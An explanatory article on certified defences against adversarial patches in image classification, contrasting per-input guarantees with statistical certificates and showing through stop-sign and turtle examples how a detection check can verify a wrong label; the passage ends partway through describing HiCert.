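# Statistical and Per-Input Guarantees in Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patches

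## Adversarial patches and the two kinds of certified defence

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small region of a picture whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make the classifier give the wrong label. The patch can be a printed sticker. Brown and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), with patches that anyone could print, place in a scene and photograph. The patches made classifiers output the attacker's chosen label even with other objects in view. Road signs have since become the standard example. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes an earlier attack, Robust Physical Perturbation, in which simple black and white stickers made a road-sign classifier output the attacker's chosen sign in both laboratory and field tests.

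A certified defence counters this threat with a proof about a particular image. Certified recovery guarantees that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer. Certified detection guarantees that no such patch can change the answer without triggering an alert. Both proofs start from a clean image, meaning the image as it would be without a patch. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these guarantees arises because images from a camera in use may already contain a patch.

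### What the attacker may do

Earlier research on fooling classifiers mostly let the attacker alter every pixel by a tiny amount. An attacker with a sticker controls only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) sets out the threat model that most certified patch defences share. The attacker can fill one square anywhere in the image with any content, even covering the object, but cannot change pixels outside the square. The attacker also knows everything about the defence, including the model's weights. The defender knows an upper bound on the size of the square, and the guarantees do not hold for larger patches.

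*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that a proof against square patches also covers any other shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged.

In symbols, let x be the clean image and y its true label. Let p be a grid of zeros and ones that marks the attacked square with ones, and z an arbitrary image. The patched versions of x form the set

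A(x) = { (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z : p any allowed square, z any image },

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The formula keeps x outside the square and takes z inside it. Setting z = x changes nothing, so A(x) contains x itself, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, note. A guarantee for all of A(x) therefore also covers the case in which nobody attached a patch.

The set of possible attacks is finite for digital images, but far too large to search. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 picture at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. Its 25 pixels, with three colour values of 256 levels each, allow roughly 10^180 contents at each position. Trying attacks one after another can therefore reveal that a defence fails, but cannot prove that it withstands every attack.

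### Why empirical defences gave way to proofs

The earliest patch defences cleaned up the image before classifying it. Digital watermarking masked out regions where the classifier's loss was unusually sensitive to the pixels. Local gradient smoothing damped regions where neighbouring pixels differed sharply, as they tend to in adversarial patches. Both did well in their designers' tests, and Chiang and colleagues largely reproduced those results with an attacker who ignored the defence. They then let the attacker take the defence into account. Against smoothing, they included the smoothing step when computing the gradients that guide the attack. Watermarking's masking step has no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as if that step left the image unchanged. Accuracy under attack fell to about 10% in both cases, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners.

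Some empirical defences hold up better under adaptive attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences for systems that locate objects in a scene, with mixed results. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD stayed relatively robust. DIFFender, which uses a generative model with built-in randomness, was less susceptible than NutNet, partly because the randomness makes an attack harder to train. But resisting the attacks tried so far is weak evidence that a defence will resist the next one. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes the evaluation of a provable defence as "agnostic to attack algorithms", meaning that it holds for any attack within the threat model.

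Chiang and colleagues built the first such defence against patches with interval arithmetic. For one patch position, they let every pixel inside the patch take any possible value and hold the others fixed. They then compute, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each value inside the network. If the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no patch content at that position can cause an error. The image is certified if this holds at every position. However, the intervals widen as they pass through the layers, and the method did not scale to large images. Later defences mostly reason about which partial views of an image a patch can touch and which it must leave intact, rather than about values inside the network.

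The definitions of the two guarantees fit on a line each. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, give them side by side, with g(x) as the label the defended system returns:

- Certified recovery of x: for every x′ in A(x), g(x′) = g(x).
- Certified detection for x: for every x′ in A(x), if g(x′) ≠ g(x), the system raises an alert on x′.

Recovery is a stronger requirement than detection. Under detection, an attacker can still trigger an alert, and the system then needs a fallback, such as a human driver. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies frequent use of the fallback as the main drawback of detection.

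There is some disagreement over what a detector should detect. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, distinguish methods that aim to flag every changed label from methods, including their own, that aim to flag every wrong label. The two aims coincide when the classifier labels the clean image correctly but differ when it does not, because a patched version that keeps the same wrong label is still harmful even though the label hasn't changed. The definition above follows the changed-label reading.

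### Recovery by voting

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, by Levine and Feizi, limits a patch's influence by classifying small parts of the image separately. Its column scheme keeps a vertical strip s pixels wide, hides everything else, and runs a base classifier on what remains. It repeats this for every starting position. Strips that run past the right edge continue from the left, so an image w pixels wide yields exactly w strips. For each strip, the base classifier may vote for one or more classes, or abstain if the strip holds too little information. The scheme outputs the class with the most votes.

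A patch m pixels wide with its left edge at position j covers pixels j to j + m − 1. A strip starting at position i covers pixels i to i + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch exactly when i lies between j − s + 1 and j + m − 1. That leaves m + s − 1 possible starting positions. The patch doesn't change any other strip, so the votes from those strips stay the same. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes from all the overlapping strips. The leading class then loses at most m + s − 1 votes and a rival gains at most the same number, so the lead shrinks by at most 2(m + s − 1). If the lead is larger than that, no patch of this width can change the prediction.

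With a patch width of m = 5 and a strip width of s = 4, a patch touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, and the threshold is 16 votes. At a lead of exactly 16 the worst patch produces a tie, and the outcome depends on how the scheme breaks it. Levine and Feizi give a tie to the class with the smaller index, its number in the list of labels. Their condition for certifying class c takes this into account. Writing n_c(x) for the votes for class c on image x, it requires, for every other class c′,

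n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2(m + s − 1) + [1 if c > c′, otherwise 0].

So a lead of 16 is enough against rivals with a higher index, while rivals with a lower index call for 17. Suppose an image has 32 strips, cat has index 3 and dog has index 5:

| Votes on the clean image | Votes after the worst patch | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| cat 24, dog 8 | cat 16, dog 16 | cat, which wins the tie: certified |
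| dog 24, cat 8 | dog 16, cat 16 | cat, which wins the tie: not certified |
| dog 24, cat 7, one abstention | dog 16, cat 15 | dog, by one vote: certified |

Other papers simplify the boundary. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie prove the result for a lead strictly greater than twice the number of touched views. This makes the tie rule irrelevant but leaves a few certifiable images uncertified.

The certificate is exact because there are only w strips and the defence can evaluate them all. Older smoothing methods hid random selections of pixels, which were far too numerous to enumerate, so they had to estimate vote shares from samples. The drawback of strips is that each one gives the base classifier little information. A four-pixel strip of a dog may look much like a four-pixel strip of a cat. Wider strips help the base classifier, but the patch then touches more of them. Levine and Feizi also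 tried small square blocks, but strips certified more images because the base classifier was more accurate on them.

### Covering masks and double masking

Masking defences instead hide a small part of the image, large enough to cover the patch, and show the model the rest. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the masks must form a covering set, meaning that for every square the attacker may use, at least one mask hides it completely. The model's label for an image under a mask is called a masked prediction. Under a mask that hides the patch, the clean and patched images are identical, so their masked predictions are the same. All proofs for masking defences rely on this equality.

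A covering set can have fewer masks than there are patch positions. Xiang and colleagues show that masks b pixels wide, moved t pixels at a time, cover every patch up to b − t + 1 pixels wide, provided that the last mask sits flush with the far edge. For example, a two-pixel patch has five possible positions in a one-dimensional image of six pixels. Covering them takes five masks if the masks are two pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, but only three if they are three pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 2 and 3. Using fewer masks means running the model fewer times, but each mask hides more of the image, which makes the model more likely to make a mistake even without an attack.

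The double-masking algorithm of PatchCleanser uses such a set for recovery. It first applies each mask in turn and returns the common label if all the masked predictions agree. If they disagree, it takes each prediction that differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask of the set as a second one. If the minority label stays the same under every second mask, the algorithm returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the algorithm returns the majority label. Xiang and colleagues prove that this yields the true label on every patched version of x whenever the model labels x correctly under every pair of masks. A first mask that hides the patch gives the true label, and adding a second mask does not change it. If a first mask gives a wrong label, some of the patch is still visible, and at least one second mask will hide it and restore the true label. The algorithm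 therefore rejects wrong minority labels. If the majority is wrong, the true label is in the minority and passes the test.

### Detection by masking, and the "if" in its theorem

Detection needs only one round of masks. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) slid a grey square somewhat larger than the patch across the image and recorded the model's label at each position. On handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, with a 5×5 patch and a 7×7 square, this gives a 22×22 grid of labels. Wherever the patch is, the square covers it completely in a 3×3 block of that grid. In its simplest form, the defence raises an alarm when two different labels each fill a 3×3 block. If the model is right throughout the block where the patch is covered, the attacker can't change the answer without making another label fill a block, which triggers the alarm. Clean images can also trigger the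 alarm when a cluster of masked predictions is wrong.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) uses a stricter and simpler rule. Its model is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square tiles and passes information between them. The defence masks a region by stopping the network from attending to the tiles there. Suppose a 30×30 image consists of nine tiles, each 10 pixels wide. A 5×5 patch can straddle the point where four tiles meet, so each mask must hide a block of 2×2 tiles, and four such blocks form a covering set.

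Let f(x) be the label for the whole image and f₁(x), …, f_k(x) the k masked predictions. The check is

v(x) = 1 if f₁(x) = f₂(x) = … = f_k(x) = f(x), and v(x) = 0 otherwise.

An outcome of 1 means "verified", and 0 means an alert. The theorem is that if the clean image x is verified, then every verified patched version x′ in A(x) has the same label as x. To prove this, let j be the index of a mask that hides the patch in x′.

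1. f(x′) = f_j(x′), because x′ passed the check.
2. f_j(x′) = f_j(x), because under mask j the two images are identical.
3. f_j(x) = f(x), because x passed the check.

Chaining them gives f(x′) = f(x), so the patch either triggers an alert or leaves the prediction unchanged. Li, Zhang and Xie prove a more general form for any collection of partial views, if every allowed attack leaves at least one view unchanged. That form extends to two patches, given suitable masks.

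The system can check line 1, which concerns the image it has received. Line 2 follows from how the defender built the masks. Line 3 concerns the clean image x, which a system that has received x′ does not have, and the outcome v(x′) = 1 does not establish that line. If the clean image would have failed the check, a patched version of it can pass with a wrong label. This is a silent failure, in which the system returns a wrong label as verified and raises no alert.

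The theorem also protects the model's label, whether or not it is correct. If the model labels a clean picture of a cat as "dog" under every mask, the picture is verified, and every patched version that passes is also labelled "dog".

### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and alerts

Researchers evaluate these defences on a test set of clean images with known labels. Clean accuracy is the share of these images that the defence labels correctly when there is no attack. For detection, it also depends on how researchers count images that raise an alert. Huang and colleagues ignore the alerts and report the accuracy of the underlying model, and they warn that earlier detection papers used a different definition.

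Certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that are both correctly labelled and certified. An image counts under the column scheme if the true class leads by the required margin, and under double masking if every two-mask prediction is correct. Under PatchCensor's rule, it counts if f(x) = y and v(x) = 1. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. For a recovery defence, it is also a lower bound on accuracy on the same test images against any attacker within the threat model. Xiang and colleagues note that certifying an image requires its true label, and they do not aim to provide guarantees for individual images in deployment.

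Evaluating detection also requires the clean alert rate, which is the share of clean images that raise an alert. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 clean images, the model labels 850 correctly, 750 pass the check, and 740 of those 750 have the right label. Clean accuracy is then 85%, certified accuracy 74% and the clean alert rate 25%. The ten images that pass with a wrong label don't count towards either accuracy or the clean alert rate.

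PatchCensor uses the same check to certify clean images and screen incoming ones, so every clean image it fails to certify also raises a false alert. In other detectors, a clean image can fail certification without raising an alert. PatchGuard++, as Zhou and colleagues describe it in their 2025 paper, raises an alert only when a masked prediction differs from the full-image prediction and has confidence above a threshold. It certifies a clean image only when every masked prediction is correct with confidence above the same threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false alerts and the number of images that can be certified. At a threshold of zero, if the full-image prediction is correct, an image is certified exactly when it raises no alert, as with PatchCensor.

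## Why passing the check does not certify the input in hand

PatchCensor runs the same check on clean test images and on images from a deployed camera. Applying its detection theorem requires knowing that the checked image has no patch, and only the researchers with the test images know this.

### Three claims called certificates

Papers on patch defences use the word "certified" for three different claims:

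- Certified detection, as defined earlier, concerns a known clean image.
- A per-input certificate concerns an input that may already contain a patch. The label of this input equals the label of the clean image behind it, which the system has never seen.
- A statistical certificate concerns a distribution of clean images. If someone draws an image from it at random, then with at least a stated probability no patch can cause a silent failure on that image.

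The theorem for masking detectors establishes only certified detection. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. Its detector hides a strip of the image, fills the gap with a model that predicts the missing content, and segments the result. It repeats this for a covering set of strips, then checks at each pixel whether all the segmentations agree with that of the unmasked image. The paper writes the theorem's premise into its definition, which guarantees a pixel's label only if the pixel passes this check on both the clean image and the image that arrives.

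Yatsura and colleagues demonstrated an attack by placing a patch covering 1% of a photograph on a car's rear window and optimising the patch's pixels over 1,000 steps, which changed the segmentation. The defence detected the attack because the pixels covering much of a building, which had passed the check on the clean photograph, failed it on the attacked one. The researchers could run the check on both photographs because they had made the attacked one from the clean one.

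A deployed system has no clean image to check, so Yatsura and colleagues conclude that detection gives no guarantee for inputs at test time, although recovery can give one. Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023 about PatchCensor and all the certified detection methods published by then.

### A stop sign verified as a yield sign

The 30×30 image with nine tiles and four masks is small enough to follow a failure from start to finish. Each mask hides a block of 2×2 tiles in one corner of the image. Suppose the image shows a stop sign, and the model recognises it except when the bottom-right block is missing:

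| What the model sees | Clean image | With a patch in the bottom-right tile |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | stop | yield |
| Top-left block hidden | stop | yield |
| Top-right block hidden | stop | yield |
| Bottom-left block hidden | stop | yield |
| Bottom-right block hidden | yield | yield |
| Result of the check | "stop", with an alert | "yield", verified |

The bottom-right tile is a corner tile, so only the bottom-right mask hides it. An attacker who puts the patch there cannot influence the model's answer under that mask, but that answer is already "yield". The patch only has to turn the other four answers to "yield". If it does, all five agree, the check returns 1, and the system reports a yield sign without an alert.

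In the three-line proof, f(x′) = f₄(x′) holds because both are "yield", and f₄(x′) = f₄(x) holds because the fourth mask hides the patch. The proof fails at f₄(x) = f(x), the only line the system cannot check, because the clean image is classified as "yield" with the fourth mask and "stop" without it.

Whether a single patch can change four answers at once depends on the model, but the proof has to assume that it can. McCoyd and colleagues call their version of this worst-case assumption "very conservative".

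The position of the patch matters as much as its content. A patched version can pass only with a label that the model already gives the clean image under every mask that hides the patch. This has different consequences in different parts of the picture:

- In the top-left tile, only the top-left mask hides the patch, and its answer stays "stop". The attacker can cause an alert but cannot get a wrong label verified.
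- In the middle tile of the right-hand edge, both right-hand masks hide the patch. One answers "stop" and the other "yield", so every patched version raises an alert.
- In the bottom-right tile, "yield" is the only label that can pass. The correct label cannot.

A 5×5 patch has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions in this image, and at 100 of them the bottom-right mask is the only one that hides the patch completely. A silent failure is therefore possible at about 15% of positions, and the attacker chooses the position.

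An ordinary photograph of a yield sign would also produce five answers of "yield". The check uses only these five labels, so its result is the same for the ordinary photograph and for the doctored stop sign.

### The mud turtle and the terrapin

Huang and colleagues found a real case of this failure in a photograph of a mud turtle from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the clean version, 69 of the model's 122 predictions were for mud turtle and 53 were for terrapin, another kind of turtle. After the attack, all 122 were for terrapin. The system labelled the clean photograph correctly but raised an alert, whereas it labelled the attacked one incorrectly and reported that label as verified.

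The total of 122 predictions fits PatchCensor's design. Its main model cuts an image into 14×14 tiles, and a mask of 4×4 tiles has 11 × 11 = 121 positions on that grid. The prediction for the whole image makes 122. The attacker could not change the predictions in which a mask covered the patch, so those must have been among the 53 that were already "terrapin" before the attack. The attacker had to change the other 69, including the one for the whole image.

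Huang and colleagues note that non-experts would also struggle to tell the two animals apart. The vote on the clean photograph was also close, with 43% of the predictions wrong. The case shows that the failure can occur with a strong modern model, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often. The mechanism does not require similar classes or a close vote, since one wrong answer out of five was enough in the stop-sign example.

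The PatchCensor article is inconsistent about what this means for users. In defining the defence, it states that a verified inference "is not influenced by any attacker" and that users can trust the prediction. But in the turtle case it presents later, the attacker changed both the label the system returned and more than half of the predictions. *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (Huang, 2023), a master's thesis on the same defence, warns that a false "certified" could reassure users during an attack.

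### What a passed check does prove

A passed check still proves something about the input in hand. The first two lines of the proof hold for every verified input, whatever the clean image was like. Together they give

f(x′) = f_j(x), where mask j hides the patch.

The label of a verified input is the label that the model gives the clean image with some region hidden by a mask j. This assumes only that any patch is within the stated size. The proof guarantees that such a mask exists, but the system does not identify which one it is.

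An attacker can get a wrong label verified by PatchCensor's check only if the model already gives that label to the clean image under some mask. Without a defence, a patch can often produce a label unrelated to the picture. McCoyd and colleagues attacked an undefended model for handwritten digits, choosing each target from the labels the model ranked least likely, and patches of 6×6 pixels still succeeded on 45% of the images. Under PatchCensor's check, a patch can get the stop sign verified as a yield sign but not as a speed limit sign. All the predictions for the clean turtle photograph were for one of two animals, so no patch within the size limit could have got it verified as a bird.

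In other words, if x′ passes, either its label matches the clean image's label or the clean image would have raised an alert. The turtle photograph is an example of the second case, which a system that receives only x′ cannot rule out.

This fact falls short of a per-input certificate because f_j(x), the model's prediction for the clean image with a region masked, can differ from f(x), its prediction for the whole clean image. The two differ when the mask hides something the prediction depends on. If no mask changed the prediction for any possible clean image, each verified input would receive the label predicted for its clean image. How much the missing guarantee matters in practice therefore depends on how often masking changes the prediction for a clean image.

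### How rare wrong masked predictions are

McCoyd and colleagues expected the dangerous pattern to be rare. They argue that a wrong label can fill a 3×3 block in a clean image's prediction grid only if the model is wrong on nine masked images.

The nine errors tend to occur together because the nine masks of a block overlap heavily and all hide the same 5×5 area. If that area contains the stroke that separates one digit from another, the model is likely to fail on all nine. McCoyd and colleagues show a clean digit that their model classifies as a 3 under most masks and as a 5 under a cluster of them. They point out that the same grid of predictions could have come from a 5 with a patch in the upper left corner. Their simplest defence raises an alarm on this digit. That is a false alarm if nobody has attacked the image, but the same cluster gives an attacker a place to put a patch.

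Their defence can also fail when only one of the nine predictions unaffected by the patch is wrong. A block votes only if all nine of its predictions agree, so the block of unaffected predictions casts no vote. In the worst case, the attacker controls the surrounding predictions and keeps the true label from filling any other block. The attacker's label then gets the only votes, and the defence raises no alarm. McCoyd and colleagues therefore certify a clean image only if every block votes for the same class. PatchCensor would raise an alert here, because the nine unaffected predictions disagree.

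In the full version of Minority Reports, an input can more easily pass the check without being safe. The defence averages the model's confidence over each block, leaving out the lowest of the nine values, and counts a vote only if the average reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the ambiguous digit passes as normal because the vote from its doubtful region no longer counts. McCoyd and colleagues acknowledge that a sticker under any such region would go undetected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, one setting had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a certified accuracy of 43.8%, so nearly half of the clean images passed with the right label although the proof did not cover them. With a lower threshold, the two figures were 78.8% and 77.6%, but there were many more false alarms. McCoyd's group suspects that many of the uncertified images are in fact safe. This may well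 be true, but certified defences are meant to provide proof of safety.

Huang and colleagues question the expectation of rarity, arguing that earlier work on detection assumed a classifier good enough to avoid unanimous mistakes, and that even powerful vision transformers make such mistakes on ImageNet. They also found that masked predictions can often disagree. With masks for patches covering 2% of the image and no extra training, 90.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images passed the check, but only 41.3% of clean German road signs did. Further training on partly hidden images raised the road-sign figure to 71.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that masks often hide an important part of a sign because the sign fills most of the picture. The theorem's premise fails for every clean image that does not pass. Not all of these images are open to a silent failure, which also requires a patch position where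 every mask hiding the patch gives the same wrong label.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless defend detection as useful in practice. They argue mainly that an attacker has no control over a prediction whose mask covers the patch. If such a prediction is wrong, the error comes from the model, not the attacker. Tests on clean images can show how often these errors occur, and the statistical certificate is based on those tests. In the thesis, Huang goes further and compares these errors to any other error the model makes on a clean image.

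The comparison leaves out the attacker's choice of where to place the patch. An attacker cannot change the answer under a mask that hides the patch, but can choose which masks hide it. In the stop-sign example, three of the four masked answers were right, and the attacker chose a position where the only answer that could not be changed was the wrong one. The consequences also differ, because an ordinary error exists before any attack, whereas the clean turtle photograph had the right label and an alert, and lost both under attack.

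The article is right that recovery does not guarantee correct labels either. A recovery defence can certify an image that the model misclassifies, and the wrong label then stays the same under every patch. This limits what any of these certificates can guarantee. But a recovery certificate does rule out what happened in the turtle case, where a patch changed a correct label to a wrong one without warning.

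### Two kinds of probability

A statistical certificate involves a probability, and so do some older certificates against other attacks. The two probabilities describe different things.

In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made rigorous in 2019, the randomness comes from the defence. According to Huang's summary, the method makes thousands of copies of one image, adds random noise to each, and has the classifier label them. Statistical inference on these labels gives a lower bound on the probability of the leading class and an upper bound on the probability of every other class. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, the method certifies the classifier as robust for this image.

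Suppose 9,000 out of 10,000 noisy copies of one image, differing only in their noise, receive the label "stop". The true share over all possible noise is probably close to 90%, and a cautious lower bound might be 89%. The bound can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. More copies give a more precise estimate.

PatchCensor adds no noise, so running it twice on the same image gives the same answers, and any particular clean image either has the guarantee or does not. Probability applies only when the image itself is drawn at random. Yatsura and colleagues state that if the test images are independent draws from a distribution, the certified share among them gives a probabilistic guarantee for a new clean image from the same distribution. Testing more photographs would make this estimate more precise, but testing more noisy copies of one photograph would not.

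Huang and colleagues conflate statistical and per-input guarantees. In their definition of the property to certify, the prediction for any x in a data distribution is correct and robust "with a probability of θ". Read literally, this assigns the probability θ to each image, as randomized smoothing assigns a confidence to its result for one image. They add that most certified defences against small changes to the whole image also offer "such a guarantee", and cite Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The comparison has some basis, because papers on those defences also report the share of test images that the defences can certify. But those defences also provide a guarantee for each image they certify, whereas PatchCensor provides none for an individual input of unknown origin.

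Huang and colleagues set θ equal to certified accuracy and suggest using it to indicate how far to trust the model once an input has passed. In the hypothetical test set of 1,000 clean images, 740 were correctly labelled and certified, so the estimate of θ is 74%. This is the estimated chance that a new clean image, drawn in the same way, will be correctly labelled and protected, not the chance that a particular verified label is right. On the clean test set, 740 of the 750 verified labels were right, or nearly 99%. Under attack, that proportion depends on which images the attacker patches and where.

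## Computing a statistical certificate from clean images

Certified accuracy on clean test images estimates how likely a new clean image is to be safe from silent failure. To turn that estimate into a statistical certificate, a tester has to settle every detail of the defence before looking at the test images:

1. Fix the maximum patch size, the masks, the model and any thresholds.
2. Draw labelled clean images at random from the distribution of interest, leaving out any image that helped to train the model or choose its settings.
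3. Run the model on each whole image and again under every mask.
4. Sort the images into four cells, by whether the check returns "verified" or an alert and whether the label for the whole image is right or wrong.
5. Divide the number of verified images with the right label by the total. This gives certified accuracy, and 1 minus certified accuracy is the estimated upper bound on silent failures.
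6. Attach a confidence interval, because another random draw would give a slightly different figure.

Running the masked predictions takes most of the computing time. With 36 masks, the detector in the 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues took 155 milliseconds per image. At that speed, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet take a little over two hours.

### The bound and its proof

Huang and colleagues give 1 minus certified accuracy as an estimated upper bound on how often the predictions that a patch cannot touch are wrong. The same number limits silent failures. Draw a clean image x with true label y at random, and let F be the event that some patched version of x fails silently. In symbols, F occurs if A(x) contains an x′ with v(x′) = 1 and f(x′) ≠ y. The claim is

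P(F) ≤ 1 − P(f(x) = y and v(x) = 1).

To prove it, suppose that f(x) = y and v(x) = 1. By the detection theorem, every verified x′ in A(x) has the correct label, f(x) = y, so F does not occur. F can therefore occur only for images that raise an alert or have the wrong label, and the probability of drawing such an image is 1 minus certified accuracy.

The bound covers an attacker who studies the image and then picks the worst position and content for the patch, but not one who picks the image, because the formula assumes that x is drawn at random.

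### The four cells on ImageNet

For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, and without extra training on masked images, PatchCensor has a clean accuracy of 81.8% and a certified accuracy of 67.2%. It verifies 73.5% of the clean images, so 73.5 − 67.2 = 6.3% are verified with a wrong label, 81.8 − 67.2 = 14.6% are correctly labelled but raise an alert, and the remaining 11.9% have a wrong label and raise an alert.

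| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Alert | 14.6% | 11.9% |

The bound on silent failures is 100 − 67.2 = 32.8%, the sum of the other three cells. The images in these cells carry different risks.

The 6.3% that are verified with a wrong label are silent failures already. No attacker is needed, because A(x) contains the clean image itself.

A patch may be able to get a wrong label verified for the 14.6% of images with the right label and an alert, as with the mud turtle. Some of these images may be safe in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

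The 11.9% of images with a wrong label and an alert are still a risk, because a patch could remove the alert. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the model mistakes for a "no limit" sign. The clean image raises an alert, but an attacker may be able to use a patch to make all the masked predictions agree on the wrong label, and the system would then report that label as verified.

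The true probability of F therefore lies between 6.3% and 32.8%, apart from sampling error. The two alert cells add up to the clean alert rate of 26.5%, which is an upper limit on how often any patch could change the model's label without an alert. A tester can measure the clean alert rate without knowing the true labels, which helps when clean images are plentiful but labelling them is expensive.

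### Other datasets and larger patches

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on CIFAR-10, on the German road signs of the GTSRB dataset and on Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes. The cells for a 2% patch, again without extra training, follow from their figures in the same way:

| Dataset | Verified, right | Verified, wrong | Alert, right | Alert, wrong | Bound on silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
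| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Food-101 | 72.3% | 2.6% | 14.2% | 10.9% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | 67.2% | 6.3% | 14.6% | 11.9% | 32.8% |
| GTSRB | 40.9% | 0.4% | 56.5% | 2.2% | 59.1% |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the bound. The model labels 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.4% of the road signs correctly, but the bound is six times as high for the road signs. Almost all of the difference comes from signs that the model classifies correctly when unmasked but misclassifies under at least one mask.

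Extra training on partly hidden images lowered the bound for road signs from 59.1% to 29.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. The same kind of training did not help on Food-101, where it raised the bound from 27.7% to 32.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the training settings did not suit the model.

The bound also rises with the size of the patch, because larger masks hide more of the picture:

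| Patch size | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 22.9% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| 2.0% | 9.9% | 27.7% | 32.8% | 59.1% |
| 8.2% | 23.8% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 81.6% |
| 25.0% | 51.5% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 93.3% |

For PatchCensor the increase comes in steps. Its model works with tiles 16 pixels wide, so it needs the same masks for every patch between 33 and 48 pixels wide. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy for a 33-pixel patch is therefore the same as for a 48-pixel patch, 61.9% instead of 67.2%.

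Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy among verified images stays high as patches grow. On ImageNet it rises from 89.7% for the smallest patch to 94.8% for the largest. But this accuracy is measured only on clean images that passed a stricter check. At the largest patch size, 62.9% of all clean images have no guarantee against a silent failure.

Anyone reusing these figures should take a whole row from the article's detailed results. Its summary table pairs a clean accuracy of 81.8% on ImageNet with a certified accuracy of 69.4%, but in the detailed tables the 81.8% belongs to the model without extra training and the 69.4% to the model with it. For GTSRB, the summary table gives a certified accuracy of 83.7%, but the detailed table gives 70.3%. Zhou and colleagues noticed this conflict and used the lower figure.

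Real attacks give some idea of how far the bound overstates the risk. Zhou and colleagues attacked the plain agreement check that PatchCensor uses, on 500 images from each of three datasets, with 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start. With patches 32 pixels wide, the attack got a wrong label verified on almost all the uncertified ImageNet images. On the GTSRB road signs, it succeeded on just over a quarter of the uncertified images. The bound therefore seems close to the true risk for ImageNet and may be loose for GTSRB. However, the attack did not account for the defence, so a better attack could succeed on more of the road signs.

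### A sharper count

The bound treats every image that fails certification as open to attack. But as the stop-sign example showed, a patched version can pass with a wrong label only if the classifier already gives the clean image that label under every mask that hides the patch.

A tester can check this for each clean image by going through the possible patch positions. At each position, the tester collects the masks that would hide the patch completely. The image is exposed if, at some position, all these masks give the same wrong label. The share of exposed images is an upper bound on P(F), and it is never higher than 1 minus certified accuracy.

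Zhou and colleagues prove part of this argument, namely that if at least one mask hiding the patch gives the true label, a patched version with a wrong label must show a disagreement. The requirement that the wrong labels also match follows from the agreement check.

How much the sharper count saves depends on how the masks overlap. Take again a one-dimensional image with pixels 0 to 5, a patch two pixels wide and masks three pixels wide. Masks starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3 are enough to cover every patch, and a tester could add a spare mask starting at pixel 1:

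| Pixels under the patch | Masks that hide it, without the spare | Masks that hide it, with the spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the model labels a clean image correctly except under mask 2. Without the spare mask, the image is exposed, because only mask 2 hides a patch on pixels 2 and 3. With the spare mask, every patch that mask 2 hides is also hidden by a mask under which the model gives the right label. The image can no longer fail silently, but it still raises an alert when clean and fails certification.

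Suppose that another image gets a wrong label only under mask 1. Without the spare mask, the defence certifies the image. With the mask added, the image loses its certification and its clean version triggers an alert, but a silent failure is still impossible. Spare masks can therefore lower certified accuracy while making silent failures rarer, and in that situation only the sharper count improves.

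There is almost nothing to gain when a covering set has no spare masks. Each mask is then the only one that hides some patch position, so a single wrong masked prediction exposes the image to a patch there. PatchCensor has no spare masks. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is three tiles wide and three tiles high, and a patch that touches all nine tiles fits under no other mask.

The sharper count can add only images for which the whole-image label is wrong and every masked prediction is right. Zhou and colleagues found one such image among the 8,751 that their ImageNet model misclassified. The sharper count is more useful for a design like Minority Reports, in which nine overlapping squares hide a typical patch.

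### Certifying images whose masked predictions disagree

Many images fail certification because of a few wrong masked predictions that the model makes with little confidence. HiCert, the detector that Zhou and colleagues introduce in their 2025 paper, uses the confidence values to certify many of these images. It has one threshold, τ, and two rules:

- It raises an alert if any masked prediction differs from the label for the whole image, or if any masked prediction has a confidence below τ.
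- It certifies a clean image if every wrong masked prediction has a confidence below τ.

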